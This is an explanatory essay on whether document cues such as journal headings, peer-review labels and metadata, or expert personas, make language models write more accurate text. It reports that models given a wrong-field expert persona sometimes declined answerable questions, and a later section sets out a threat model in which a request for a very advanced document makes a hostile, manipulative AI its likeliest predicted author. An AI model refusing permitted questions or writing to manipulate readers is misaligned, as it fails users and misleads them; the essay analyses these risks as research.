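Mancelle's features describe what is in a passage. No test prompted Mancelle to write correct text, and a false statement about circuits would get the same subject score as a true one. On general tests, Mancelle did slightly worse than Pythia with comparable fine-tuning, scoring 35.0% to Pythia's 38.6% on MMLU and 14.0% to 15.2% on HumanEval. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap to repeating the same training text nearly ten times.

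Steering a text can also make it less accurate. To create conversations for fine-tuning, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini answer questions and bring a given subject into its answers, but told it not to change any answer that had to be right. In 14.6% of the cases with a definite answer, the steered reply still contradicted an unsteered reply to the same question. The researchers removed those conversations from the training data.

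The 844 descriptions are a poor guide to what the units do. A unit described as "careful reasoning" might only respond to passages that talk about being careful, so switching it on might not improve the model's reasoning. The researchers chose units for a subject in two ways, by matching descriptions alone and by calculating from example texts. The similarity between the two choices was 0.03, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Training a small network to correct the description-based choice raised the similarity to 0.41.

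A more promising approach would be to send a judge's rating of each passage through the separate channel, and to splice good and bad passages together in training so that the rating often doesn't match the quality of the preceding text. Researchers could then run the Codex test with a "high" rating that the buggy functions couldn't change. This would take a lot of computing, because a judge would have to rate every passage instead of every document. Castillo and colleagues estimate that even without a judge, labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much computing as the training itself.

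## Asking for a scientific paper

A base model can recognise a scientific paper without a special label, because papers have abstracts, numbered sections and reference lists, and training corpora usually contain many of them. A user who wants careful text about a drug's side effects could type the heading of a journal article, add "accepted after peer review" and let the model continue. That phrase normally means experts checked the work, so it ought to be a better quality label than a rating from another language model.

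No published experiment seems to have given a base model the same questions with and without the form of a peer-reviewed paper and counted the true answers. The closest experiments tested related cues. When Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto started GPT-3's trivia answers with phrases like "two recent studies", accuracy was unremarkable. Weller and colleagues found that pointing models to PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, increased the overlap between their answers and PubMed text. But most of those models were instruction-tuned, and naming a database in a question is different from presenting the first lines of a paper. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) uses prompts that ask for a paragraph that "holds up under peer review", but they ask an assistant to revise existing text.

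*PaperScorer* (2026) gives a reason to expect little from the words "accepted after peer review". It tested whether language models could tell which papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had been accepted. Open models without special training predicted acceptance for almost every paper. With a full review form and an instruction to be critical, one of them identified 31.8% of the rejected papers, but its overall accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than chance. Training the same models on the task improved their predictions, so the papers contain some sign of whether they were accepted. A model that hasn't learned to use that sign has little to guide it when a header labels the paper as accepted. This evidence is only indirect, because judging a paper on request and writing one may draw on different abilities.

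### Galactica, a model trained mostly on papers

Galactica, which Meta released in November 2022, goes further than any header because it was trained mostly on scientific papers. Its corpus had 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million papers (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, *Galactica*, 2022). Code, reference works and scientific databases made up most of the rest, and ordinary web pages made up only 1%. The largest version had 120 billion parameters and was trained on about four passes through the corpus. The corpus also included some question-and-answer tasks (0.3% of the tokens), so Galactica isn't quite a pure base model.

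In the mixture formula, a paper's heading can at most move all the probability to scientific documents. Galactica was trained on little else, so nearly all its probability is on them even without a prompt. Its mistakes therefore give a rough idea of how many false statements a model of similar ability would still make if the heading worked perfectly.

Training on papers gave Galactica a lot of specialised knowledge. Asked to write out 434 equations from their names, it got 68.2% right, compared with 49.0% for a version of GPT-3 and 8.9% for OPT, a larger general model from Meta. It did less well on basic material, scoring 69.4% on high-school biology, compared with 80.3% for Chinchilla, a smaller general model from DeepMind. Taylor and colleagues suspect that a corpus of papers favours graduate-level science, so a paper may be the wrong document to ask for on an elementary question.

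Training on scientific papers did not make Galactica generally truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it chose the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT and a little over 20% for random guessing. Taylor and colleagues conclude that bad training data can't be the only reason language models do poorly on this test. Scientific papers also seldom discuss everyday myths, which may partly explain the low score.

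One of Galactica's document cues did improve its answers. Finished papers often omit intermediate steps, so Taylor and colleagues added about 21,500 problems with fuller working to the training corpus and put a special marker before the working. Prompting with that marker raised the largest model's average on a set of maths tests from 35.8% to 41.3%. Its score rose from 38.1% to 54.2% on elementary maths but fell from 33% to 27% on abstract algebra.

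### Citations on request

Taylor and colleagues also put special markers around every reference in the training papers. The markers enclosed the title of the cited work and an author's surname. To get a reference from Galactica, a user supplied the text of a paper up to the opening marker, and the model wrote what came next. The table compares Galactica's accuracy with that of the best search method they tried.

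| Reference to supply | Galactica, 125 million parameters | Galactica, 120 billion parameters | Best search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of a machine learning concept | 7.0% | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| Source of another scientific concept | 6.4% | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| Work cited at a given point in a real paper | 7.1% | 36.6% | 8.2% |

The last row is a harsh test because it counts only the paper that the original author cited, when others might have fit equally well. Galactica clearly learned a lot about which papers belong where. But unlike a search engine, which can only return papers that exist, Galactica writes a title one token at a time and can produce one that no paper has. Taylor and colleagues also tried identifying papers by codes instead of titles. Titles gave better accuracy, but smaller models made up more references when using them.

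The opening marker is about as strong a cue as a developer could make. In training, a reference copied from an actual paper always followed it, and in 2022 very few of those references can have been fabricated. The largest model still failed to give the cited work in most of the real papers. A clearer cue would not have helped, because the marker already established what kind of text to write and the model lacked the knowledge to fill it in correctly.

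### Why Meta withdrew the demo

Meta opened a public demo of Galactica and took it down on 17 November 2022, after three days of criticism. According to VentureBeat, users objected to output that sounded plausible but was false, and that was in some cases highly offensive.

Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research, told VentureBeat a year later that Galactica had been a research project, and that people had wrongly expected a product that would write their papers. Pineau also said that Galactica made things up less often than other models because of its scientific training. VentureBeat gives no figures, but this claim and the complaints could both be true, because a model can make fewer errors than others while each error is harder to notice. A false statement in the form of an encyclopedia entry or a paper looks just like a true one. Codex's subtle bugs were also a problem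 because they were hard to notice.

Taylor and colleagues had written that a way to check outputs was critical for any practical use and was still missing. They had also used Galactica to help write their paper, including to recommend missing citations.

### Invented references

Newer models still invent references when the prompt requires them. For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten chat models for scholarly references in four fields and searched three databases for the 69,557 references they gave. The share without a good match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are somewhat too high, because a closer check of 75 unmatched references found that 8 were real. When Naser raised the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation.

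That control helps judge how well a paper's format works as a cue. A paper has to cite something every few sentences, whether or not the model knows a suitable source, so asking for one creates many chances for error that a plain answer would avoid. Gaps in the model's knowledge then matter more. An earlier study that Naser cites found that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression and 28 to 29% on less familiar disorders. Agreement between models is a better guide than format to whether a reference is real. When at least three of Naser's models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time.

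Invented references have also entered the scientific literature, and future base models will be trained on them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Typing errors and obscure sources had always made some references impossible to match, so they counted only the rise above the pre-ChatGPT rate. In August 2025 this excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a site for biology papers not yet reviewed, and 1.91% on SSRN, a similar site for social science and law. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones.

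The true number is quite uncertain. A letter to The Lancet led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University found 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many for a single month in the same archive. The letter counted individual references that failed a strict check, which probably misses many. Zhao and colleagues based their estimate on the excess of failed matches, some of which could have other new causes. Both found that the problem has grown quickly. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the letter found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026.

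The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that fabricated references fit the paper's topic, follow the correct format and credit real researchers. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, and all of them suited its narrow surgical subject. Zhao and colleagues found that when an invented reference names real scientists, they tend to be prominent, with 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. A language model evidently assigns higher probability to well-known authors, which makes the invented reference more convincing.

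Peer review doesn't catch many of them. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references to their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. At NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, at least three reviewers read each submission. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* describes an analysis of 4,841 papers accepted in 2025, which found at least 100 invented references in 51 of them. (GPTZero, the company behind the analysis, sells a tool for checking citations.)

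Acceptance is still some evidence of a paper's quality. Moderators at arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before review, reject some submissions. Invented references were 4.5 times as common in the rejected papers as in the accepted ones, even though moderators don't check reference lists systematically. But reviewers mostly assess the argument and methods, so their approval is weak evidence about details they seldom check.

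### A prompt can only specify what someone would observe

Hubinger and colleagues explain why better wording can't ensure that a document that looks reliable is true. They compare a language model to a system that predicts what a security camera will show. Suppose the camera watches a diamond in a vault, and a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen with its picture in front of the lens. The camera shows a diamond before and after the theft, so asking the system for a future in which the camera shows a diamond doesn't exclude the one with the thief.

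The procedure that turned events in the world into a language model's training text works like a camera. A user can specify that this camera recorded a paper with a certain title at a journal's web address, with a date and a note of acceptance. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional, because it fixes what someone would observe. The observation doesn't include whether the paper's claims are true, so the user can only add details that are more common around true papers than around false ones.

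They think that adding real dates and web addresses to training documents would make a request for a paper from a particular site less likely to produce a parody from somewhere else. They suggest inserting these details at random points in each document. But a model will give the metadata less weight if its training suggests that some of it is false. Developers should therefore keep the training metadata as genuine as they can and publicly commit to doing so. Users can still put false addresses in prompts without weakening the metadata's effect, as long as no false addresses reach the training data.

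Bylines can be false too. Maiberg (2026) reports in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* that fake AI-generated authors with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen now appear in the academic record.

### A paper that solves an open problem

Suppose that mathematicians have failed for fifty years to prove an invented statement, the Hale conjecture. A user gives a base model this heading:

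```
Annals of Discrete Structures
Accepted after peer review
A Proof of the Hale Conjecture
Abstract. We prove
```

A document with this heading could be a correct proof, a sincere but flawed attempt, a hoax, or the work of an AI system. The invented figures below show how many of 1,000 documents with this title would also have the journal's heading.

| Document | With this title | With the heading as well | Share of those with the heading |
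|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof by people | 5 | 3 | 7.5% |
| Sincere but wrong proof by people | 800 | 16 | 40% |
| Hoax, parody or fiction | 45 | 9 | 22.5% |
| Text by an AI system, right or wrong | 150 | 12 | 30% |

The heading makes a correct human proof fifteen times as likely, up from 0.5%, because reviewers reject most wrong proofs. It is a very good cue by the standards of the earlier examples, but a correct human proof is still the least likely of the four possibilities. The heading also makes a hoax five times as likely, because hoaxers deliberately copy such headings.

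The opening of the paper would hardly differ between these cases. A wrong proof has the same confident abstract and sequence of lemmas as a correct one, and its only fault may be a single step on page 20. Even if the model predicted that the paper most likely contains a correct proof, it might be unable to find that proof and might instead write fluent mathematics with a gap in the middle.

Hubinger and colleagues saw something similar with a real request. They also tried davinci, the GPT-3 base model, in the test with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". Its output was mostly repetition and memorised passages, because they always took the most likely next token. As far as they could tell, though, davinci also treated the title as belonging to a document that contained no such solution, which was an accurate prediction for a paper written at the time.

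They don't consider fiction and jokes a serious obstacle in the long run, because the user can add more observations, which would rarely all be true of a hoax. A prompt for an important textbook could state that it stayed online for several days, that it didn't appear on 1 April, and that independent experts published detailed analyses of it and news outlets covered it. The prompt could even include cryptographically signed endorsements.

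However, a very long list of reassuring details is itself unusual. At some point the most likely explanation may be that someone wrote the text as a prompt for a language model, and an accurate model would then predict the rest of the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure how models will handle this, but they expect developers to deal with it because a model that continued people's prompts this way would be of little use.

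In mathematics, running a proof-checking program on the model's output is a better check than any heading because it tests the output itself. A note in the prompt that a computer had verified the proof would be one more observation, which the user could make up. Hubinger and colleagues consider accepting only proofs that a machine can check, but reject this as a general answer because people don't know how to verify most useful documents formally.

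### Reasons for optimism and the human ceiling

Despite these problems, Hubinger and colleagues think careful conditioning is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. One reason is that predicting text is a simple goal, so they think a model trained only to predict is relatively unlikely to develop hidden aims. They also expect documents by people, even unusual people, to be fairly safe to read.

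A prompt can also describe circumstances in which people would do better work than they do today. For example, it could place a group of excellent researchers at the start of a long project and ask for their report several years later. To predict the report well, the model would have to work out what the group would discover. That requires following a chain of events far beyond its training data, which the models of the time probably could not do. GPT-3.5, for instance, tended to write articles from the future as though the date were still the present.

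Hubinger and colleagues consider it practically impossible to use conditioning to safely get results better than the best work any conceivable human society could produce. The limit is on safety more than on ability. A powerful model might well be able to write a document that good, but a request for it would imply that no human was the author.

They therefore advise against asking for more than the model can produce. A developer could list prompts that describe increasingly remarkable documents, measure how good the results are, and stop when they no longer improve. By this standard, it is a mistake to ask for a full solution to a famous problem that the model can't solve, because the request adds risk without making the model more capable.

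### When an AI is the likeliest author

In 1990, a record of an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from two exceptional human players. By 2022, a record of the same game would almost certainly have come from a computer. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same shift in research as AI systems improve, so that asking for a better paper increasingly means asking for one written by an AI.

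They noticed an early sign of this in text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned relative of GPT-3. Given only the title "The future of AI", it wrote a bland article. When they asked it to predict who had written the article, it answered "an AI writer". When they instead asked for the author right after the title, with no article yet written, it gave the name Sophia. The article's style may have made an AI author seem more likely, or a line about the author so late in a text may be typical of AI writing. This is a single example, and the instruction tuning could have encouraged the model to mention AI.

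Their main worry is about hostile authors. Let a be the probability, in the model's estimation, that a powerful and malicious AI already exists, and let s be the probability that such an AI would produce exactly the document in the prompt. Let h be the probability that people would produce it. When a is small, the probability that the document comes from the hostile AI is roughly

a·s / (a·s + h)

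Hubinger and colleagues assume that s is close to 1, because an AI that knew what people would ask for could arrange for it to appear. If a is one in 10,000 and people have a 1% chance of producing the document, the hostile AI accounts for about 1% of the prediction. That share rises to about 99% if people have only a one-in-a-million chance. This matters even if the model isn't very capable, because a rough imitation of a text meant to manipulate its readers could still do harm.

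The argument depends mostly on the assumption about s. A hostile AI would have little reason to forge a proof of the Hale conjecture, and if s were one in a million, the 99% would fall to about 0.01%. The worry is more plausible for documents that people would act on, such as a plan for controlling advanced AI, the example that most concerns Hubinger and colleagues.

They consider several remedies. A prompt could describe a world with less AI, for instance after a disaster that destroyed the factories for computer chips. Developers could also train only on old text, or remove everything written by AI from newer text. But unlikely disasters make the prompt stranger, old text leaves out recent knowledge, and if any AI text gets past the filter, the model can learn that such documents do occur.

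### Published papers after ChatGPT

AI authors can change what a paper's heading implies just by being common, even if they are neither malicious nor brilliant. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimated how common AI help has become in 1.19 million biomedical papers, nearly all from journals. They used 379 words that suddenly became more frequent after ChatGPT's release, such as "delves" and "potential".

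Let q be the share of papers that contain a given word, and p the share that would contain it without AI, which they projected from the years 2018 to 2022. If AI helped with a share β of the papers, then

β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the smallest share of AI-assisted papers that could explain the rise, calculated as if every one of them contains the word. In December 2025, for example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%, so AI had helped with at least 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%, of them. Combining many words gives a tighter bound. For full papers, the estimate was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, and it reached 89% in December 2025.

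The share of astronomy papers written with language-model assistance has risen similarly. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates it at 20% in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026.

These figures cover any detectable help from AI, including grammar corrections in one section, so they don't mean that AI wrote nine papers out of ten. In random passages of equal length from December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68% of discussion passages but only 32% of methods passages. The estimates for 2025 were much lower in countries where most people are native English speakers (37%) than elsewhere (72%), as one would expect if many authors mainly want help with the language. Some of the increase could also come from people who have picked up chatbot vocabulary, although researchers report similar levels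 of AI use in surveys.

Prompting a base model trained on recent papers with the cue "published paper" now largely elicits the kind of text that an AI has helped to write. That help doesn't necessarily make the content less true. A chemist can have a chatbot correct the English of a sound paper without making the science worse, and an AI system may also find mistakes that its user missed. The clearest evidence of harm is about invented references. Zhao and colleagues found more of them in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI, and fields with more signs of AI also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44).

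Good prose has probably lost more of its value as a cue than acceptance has. Suppose, as another invented example, that 60% of careful papers and 20% of careless ones used to have polished English. It would then have multiplied the odds that a paper was careful by three. If chatbots raise both shares to 90%, polished English no longer changes those odds. Holzwarth and colleagues observed part of this shift. By 2025, the vocabulary of papers from countries with and without a majority of native English speakers had become very similar. Details that take work to produce, such as data that other researchers can reanalyse, should keep more of their value, though a model can also imitate descriptions of them.

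Filtering AI text out of the corpus has also become much harder. Removing every recent biomedical paper written with AI help would leave very few, and Holzwarth and colleagues' method estimates the share of such papers in a whole collection without identifying which ones they are. A user can still ask for a paper from before ChatGPT by putting an early date, such as 2019, in the heading. That should reduce the weight on AI authors, but it also asks the model to leave out everything researchers have learned since.

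## Whether document cues do better than expert personas

To get careful work from a model, people more often give it an expert persona, such as a leading physicist or a world-class programmer, than describe the document they want. Two recent studies tested such personas on instruction-tuned models and found that they did little to improve correctness.

### Expert personas on hard exam questions

Savir Basil, Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at Wharton's Generative AI Labs gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions in one test and 300 similarly hard ones in another, covering science, engineering and law. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, the prompts either had no persona or assigned the model one, which was an expert in the right subject, an expert in the wrong subject, or a less knowledgeable character such as a layperson or a child.

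Expert personas usually did no better than no persona. The few gains were small and limited to particular models, and matching the expert to the subject made little difference. Ignorant personas had a clearer effect, and asking for a toddler's answer lowered accuracy in four of the six models. This difference makes sense if chat models already answer exam questions about as well as they can, which leaves little for an expert persona to improve.

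Models given an expert persona from the wrong field sometimes declined to answer because the question was outside that field, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts. Meincke still recommends personas for shaping the tone and presentation of an answer.

### Knowledge and presentation

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) measured knowledge and presentation separately in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They tested knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They used MT-Bench for open-ended requests, with another language model rating each answer out of 10.

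In the paper's main example, accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. The long personas raised MT-Bench ratings by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. On one test, a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests the model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%.

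These figures closely match the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The results are less uniform across five models, each given an expert persona matched to the subject. The two models whose names start with R1 are reasoning models.

| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, expert | MT-Bench, no persona | MT-Bench, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 7.56 | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.16 |
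| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 7.23 | 7.46 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 6.51 | 6.73 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 6.78 | 6.73 |

Every model did worse on MMLU with an expert persona. Personas improved presentation less consistently, and Mistral's ratings fell in all eight MT-Bench categories, including writing and role-play.

Some of Llama's large drop on MMLU probably came from the persona disrupting how the model gave its answers, rather than from lost knowledge. Its social science score fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model may have produced text that the scoring program couldn't read.

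The gains on MT-Bench are also hard to interpret, because the ratings mix correctness with presentation. Hu and colleagues think the science persona helped by producing the structured format the judge expected, without adding facts. In another of their examples, a persona made the answer worse. Asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3, Mistral correctly answered 35/36. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine outcomes below 3, when there is only one.

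Expertise doesn't seem to explain any of R1-Llama-8B's gain. The matching expert persona raised its MT-Bench rating from 6.51 to 6.73, but the average over all twelve personas in the study, most of them unsuited to the task, was 6.75. Hu and colleagues suggest that the extra text itself helped the reasoning models. Comparing an expert persona only with an empty prompt would have suggested that the expertise caused the gain.

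They then built PRISM, a system that trains a small add-on to imitate the persona's answers where the model had rated them better, and switches the add-on off for other requests. Qwen's MT-Bench rating rose to 7.76, and its MMLU score stayed at 71.7%.

### What carries over to base models

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts a model toward following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts. In their tests, models with more training in following system prompts tended to lose more accuracy on MMLU when given a persona. If this explanation is right, personas may do much less harm to a base model, which has had no such training.

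The lack of benefit may not carry over to base models either. Developers have already trained chat models to give good answers, whereas a base model could continue an exam question with a weak student's attempt. Describing an expert author might make that less likely. In the mixture formula, a persona is evidence about the class of document, just as a header is, and its value depends on what usually follows such descriptions in the training text.

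"You are an expert physicist" is an unusual line in an ordinary document. In older text it might come from a game or a story, while in recent text it probably often comes from a published chatbot prompt, followed by the chatbot's answer. A base model trained on recent text might therefore take the line as a sign of a chatbot transcript, in which case the persona prompt would itself be a document cue. A byline or a short biography would be a more natural way to indicate that the author is an expert.

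### Personas and documents on the same model

There are a few rough comparisons on base models. In Reynolds and McDonell's translation test, the "masterful French translator" prompt and the bare bilingual format scored about the same. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tried a wider range of prompts on the largest GPT-3, using 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They counted "I have no comment" as true, so they also recorded whether each answer was informative. The last column of the table shows the share of answers that were informative but not true, calculated by subtracting the share that were both true and informative from the share that were informative.

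| Prompt | True | True and informative | Informative but false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 28.9% | 23.4% | 70.6% |
| After some trivia questions and answers | 20.4% | 18.2% | 79.4% |
| In a blog post | 35.7% | 24.0% | 62.9% |
| In an online chat | 47.5% | 23.3% | 51.7% |
| Answers by "Professor Smith" | 58.1% | 21.4% | 41.9% |
| After a conspiracy theorist's answers | 12.5% | 10.9% | 86.8% |

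The Professor Smith prompt produced by far the most true answers, but slightly fewer that were both true and informative than GPT-3 gave to the question alone. Its instructions were to research each answer carefully, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The prompt mostly replaced false answers with refusals, which is valuable if a false answer does more harm than none, but it didn't get more facts out of the model. We also can't separate the effect of the professor's title from that of the instructions.

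The blog post prompt produced the most answers that were both true and informative, but only about five more out of 817 than the question alone. The post was attributed to an anonymous user called Alex9137, and nothing in it suggested careful work, so the test compares a persona with a kind of document but not with a sign of quality. The low score after trivia questions is partly due to how Lin and colleagues built the test. They wrote more than half of the questions by testing drafts on GPT-3 with that prompt and discarding those it consistently answered correctly.

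The database-query task in the Copilot study led by Pearce comes closer to comparing the effects of naming an author, claiming quality and including good code in the prompt.

| Added to the file | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 of 25 |
| The lead developer of urllib3 as author | 4 of 25 |
| A comment asking for "a secure manner" | 10 of 25 |
| A comment about a "fixed sql injection vulnerability" | 12 of 25 |
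| Another database function, without the flaw | 0 of 18 |
| Another database function, with the flaw | 17 of 18 |

Naming a respected author made no clear difference, and the two comments if anything made the code less safe, though with so few programs these differences could be chance. Comments about fixed vulnerabilities may be more common in files that have such problems, as may mentions of bugs like the one in the Codex experiment's instruction. The surrounding code mattered far more than the named author or the comments. Copilot could have copied how the other function built its query, so the result doesn't show that it inferred a careful author, but the practical advice for someone editing a file is the same either way.

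In the ChatGPT tests by Weller and colleagues, "Answer according to Wikipedia" outscored the confident "expert editor" prompt by 5.6 points on TriviaQA but by 1.3 points on HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from several articles.

### What a document cue can add

The best argument for document cues is that they can refer to checks that don't depend on the author. Suppose experts write correct programs 80% of the time, and a test suite passes every correct program and a tenth of the wrong ones. Of 100 expert programs, 80 correct ones and 2 wrong ones pass. About 98% of the programs that pass are correct, so "passed its tests" describes a much better set of programs than "written by an expert".

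AlphaCode's training data labeled each program as correct or incorrect. Competitors on Codeforces often submit wrong programs before a correct one, so the label could separate programs by the same person, which a description of the author couldn't do.

However, AlphaCode had learned its label in training, whereas an ordinary base model may not have learned what a similar phrase implies. Made-up web addresses hardly changed the average score of one such model.

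Document cues also avoid giving the model a character with unwanted traits. A physicist persona may decline a legal question, and an expert persona drawn from fiction may be arrogant or careless. A heading such as "Solutions, corrected edition" doesn't create that problem. But each kind of document has its own conventions. For example, a scientific paper calls for references, and Cui and colleagues' "high" label calls for long function names. As with personas, the user has to choose a kind of document that suits the task.

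### Truthful authors

Every document has some kind of author, so document cues could work by describing authors indirectly. Reynolds and McDonell wrote that predicting how GPT-3 will respond to a prompt "involves modelling virtual human writer(s)". *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) develops a similar idea into a theory of why models sometimes tell the truth.

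In this theory, text comes from many "agents", each with its own beliefs and style. No agent is right about everything, but truthful agents resemble one another, for example by writing formally and agreeing on certain facts. A model can group them into a truthful persona. It then infers from a prompt whether that persona is likely to be the writer, and answers accordingly.

Their first test used Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, and questions from TruthfulQA. They trained simple classifiers to predict from Alpaca's internal activity whether its answer would be true. The best classifier scored about 65% before Alpaca started answering (on weighted F1, a measure of accuracy that accounts for unequal group sizes). This may be because the style of a question, or a false assumption in it, indicates what kind of author would answer. The classifier may instead have detected which questions were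 easier. Joshi and colleagues showed that topic alone can't explain the result, but questions on the same topic can still differ in difficulty.

They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions. On the rest, which concerned unrelated facts, the share of true answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't raise it. This suggests that Alpaca learned a general tendency to answer truthfully or falsely. But Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model could have learned a habit that suits this test, such as answering "no". On another set of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised the share of true answers only from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 30.7%.

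Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment gives better support, because they controlled all the training text. Each line had an agent's name followed by an equation with an invented operator. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, if the true meaning was addition and the false one was subtraction, the true answer for 3 and 2 was 5 and the false answer was 1. They trained a small model on these lines and tested it on an operator that some agents had never used.

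When the corpus had some agents who were truthful about every operator and others who were false about every operator, the model generalised to new equations, completing them correctly for a truthful agent and falsely for an untruthful one. In a second corpus, the agents who used all the operators were each truthful about a different pair of them. The model then showed no clear pattern and tended to give the false answer for the most truthful agent. With the first corpus, classifiers could detect both the true and the false answer inside the model before it wrote either, so it had apparently computed both and then selected one. If language models do the same, a good cue only needs to change which answer the model selects.

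The experiment supports document cues as much as personas. Each agent in it is only a name that appears before reliable or unreliable equations, so the name could equally stand for a website or a stamp saying "checked". Joshi and colleagues' examples of agents include the BBC and Wikipedia, which publish the work of many people. According to the theory, a cue of either kind, such as "peer-reviewed", will help with a new subject only if the model has learned that texts with that cue have something in common across subjects.

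Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later trained a one-layer model on text without named authors, in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements and false ones alongside false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, then over a longer period learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict later text. Experiments on existing language models supported the same pattern. So true statements earlier in a document could make true ones more likely later, without any description of who wrote them.

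A model could also learn to recognise text that sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested this by filling prompts with obviously true or false claims, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested models on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pretraining, models alternated between following what was true and what sounded true. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) cites research in which models with conflicting knowledge followed the more formal and polished text. An expert persona and a journal heading both suggest formal, plausible prose, so either could lead a model to the wrong answer when the truth sounds odd.

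### How to compare them directly

A fair experiment would vary the author and the checking separately, because an "expert's peer-reviewed paper" combines the two. These invented headers put them in conflict:

```
Solution by a first-year student. Checked and corrected by two examiners.
Solution by a professor of physics. Rough notes, not checked by anyone.
```

If the first header led to more correct answers, the model would be using information about the checking that a description of the author doesn't contain. If the second did, the author would matter more, at least with this wording. Testing two more headers, for the student's unchecked notes and the professor's checked solution, would show how much each factor adds.

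The researchers should also test each question with no header and with a neutral header of the same length, perhaps one giving the page number and printing date. These comparisons matter because Hu and colleagues found that unsuitable personas helped one model as much as expert ones. The researchers should write several versions of each header and choose among them using a separate set of questions. Otherwise, the type of cue with more versions has more chances of a lucky score.

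The main test should use a base model, with its instruction-tuned version given the same prompts for comparison. Running code against hidden tests, or checking a final number, would measure correctness without rewarding style. Refusals and unreadable answers should each be counted separately, because otherwise a header that makes the model more cautious can appear to make it more accurate, as the Professor Smith prompt did. For longer answers, an editor could rewrite them all in the same plain style before one group of judges checks individual claims. Another group could rate the original prose.

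Such a test needs more questions than the usual few hundred. If two headers give different results on a fifth of the questions, about 1,700 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points. Some of the questions should have surprising answers, so that a header would do badly on them if it only makes the model write what sounds right.
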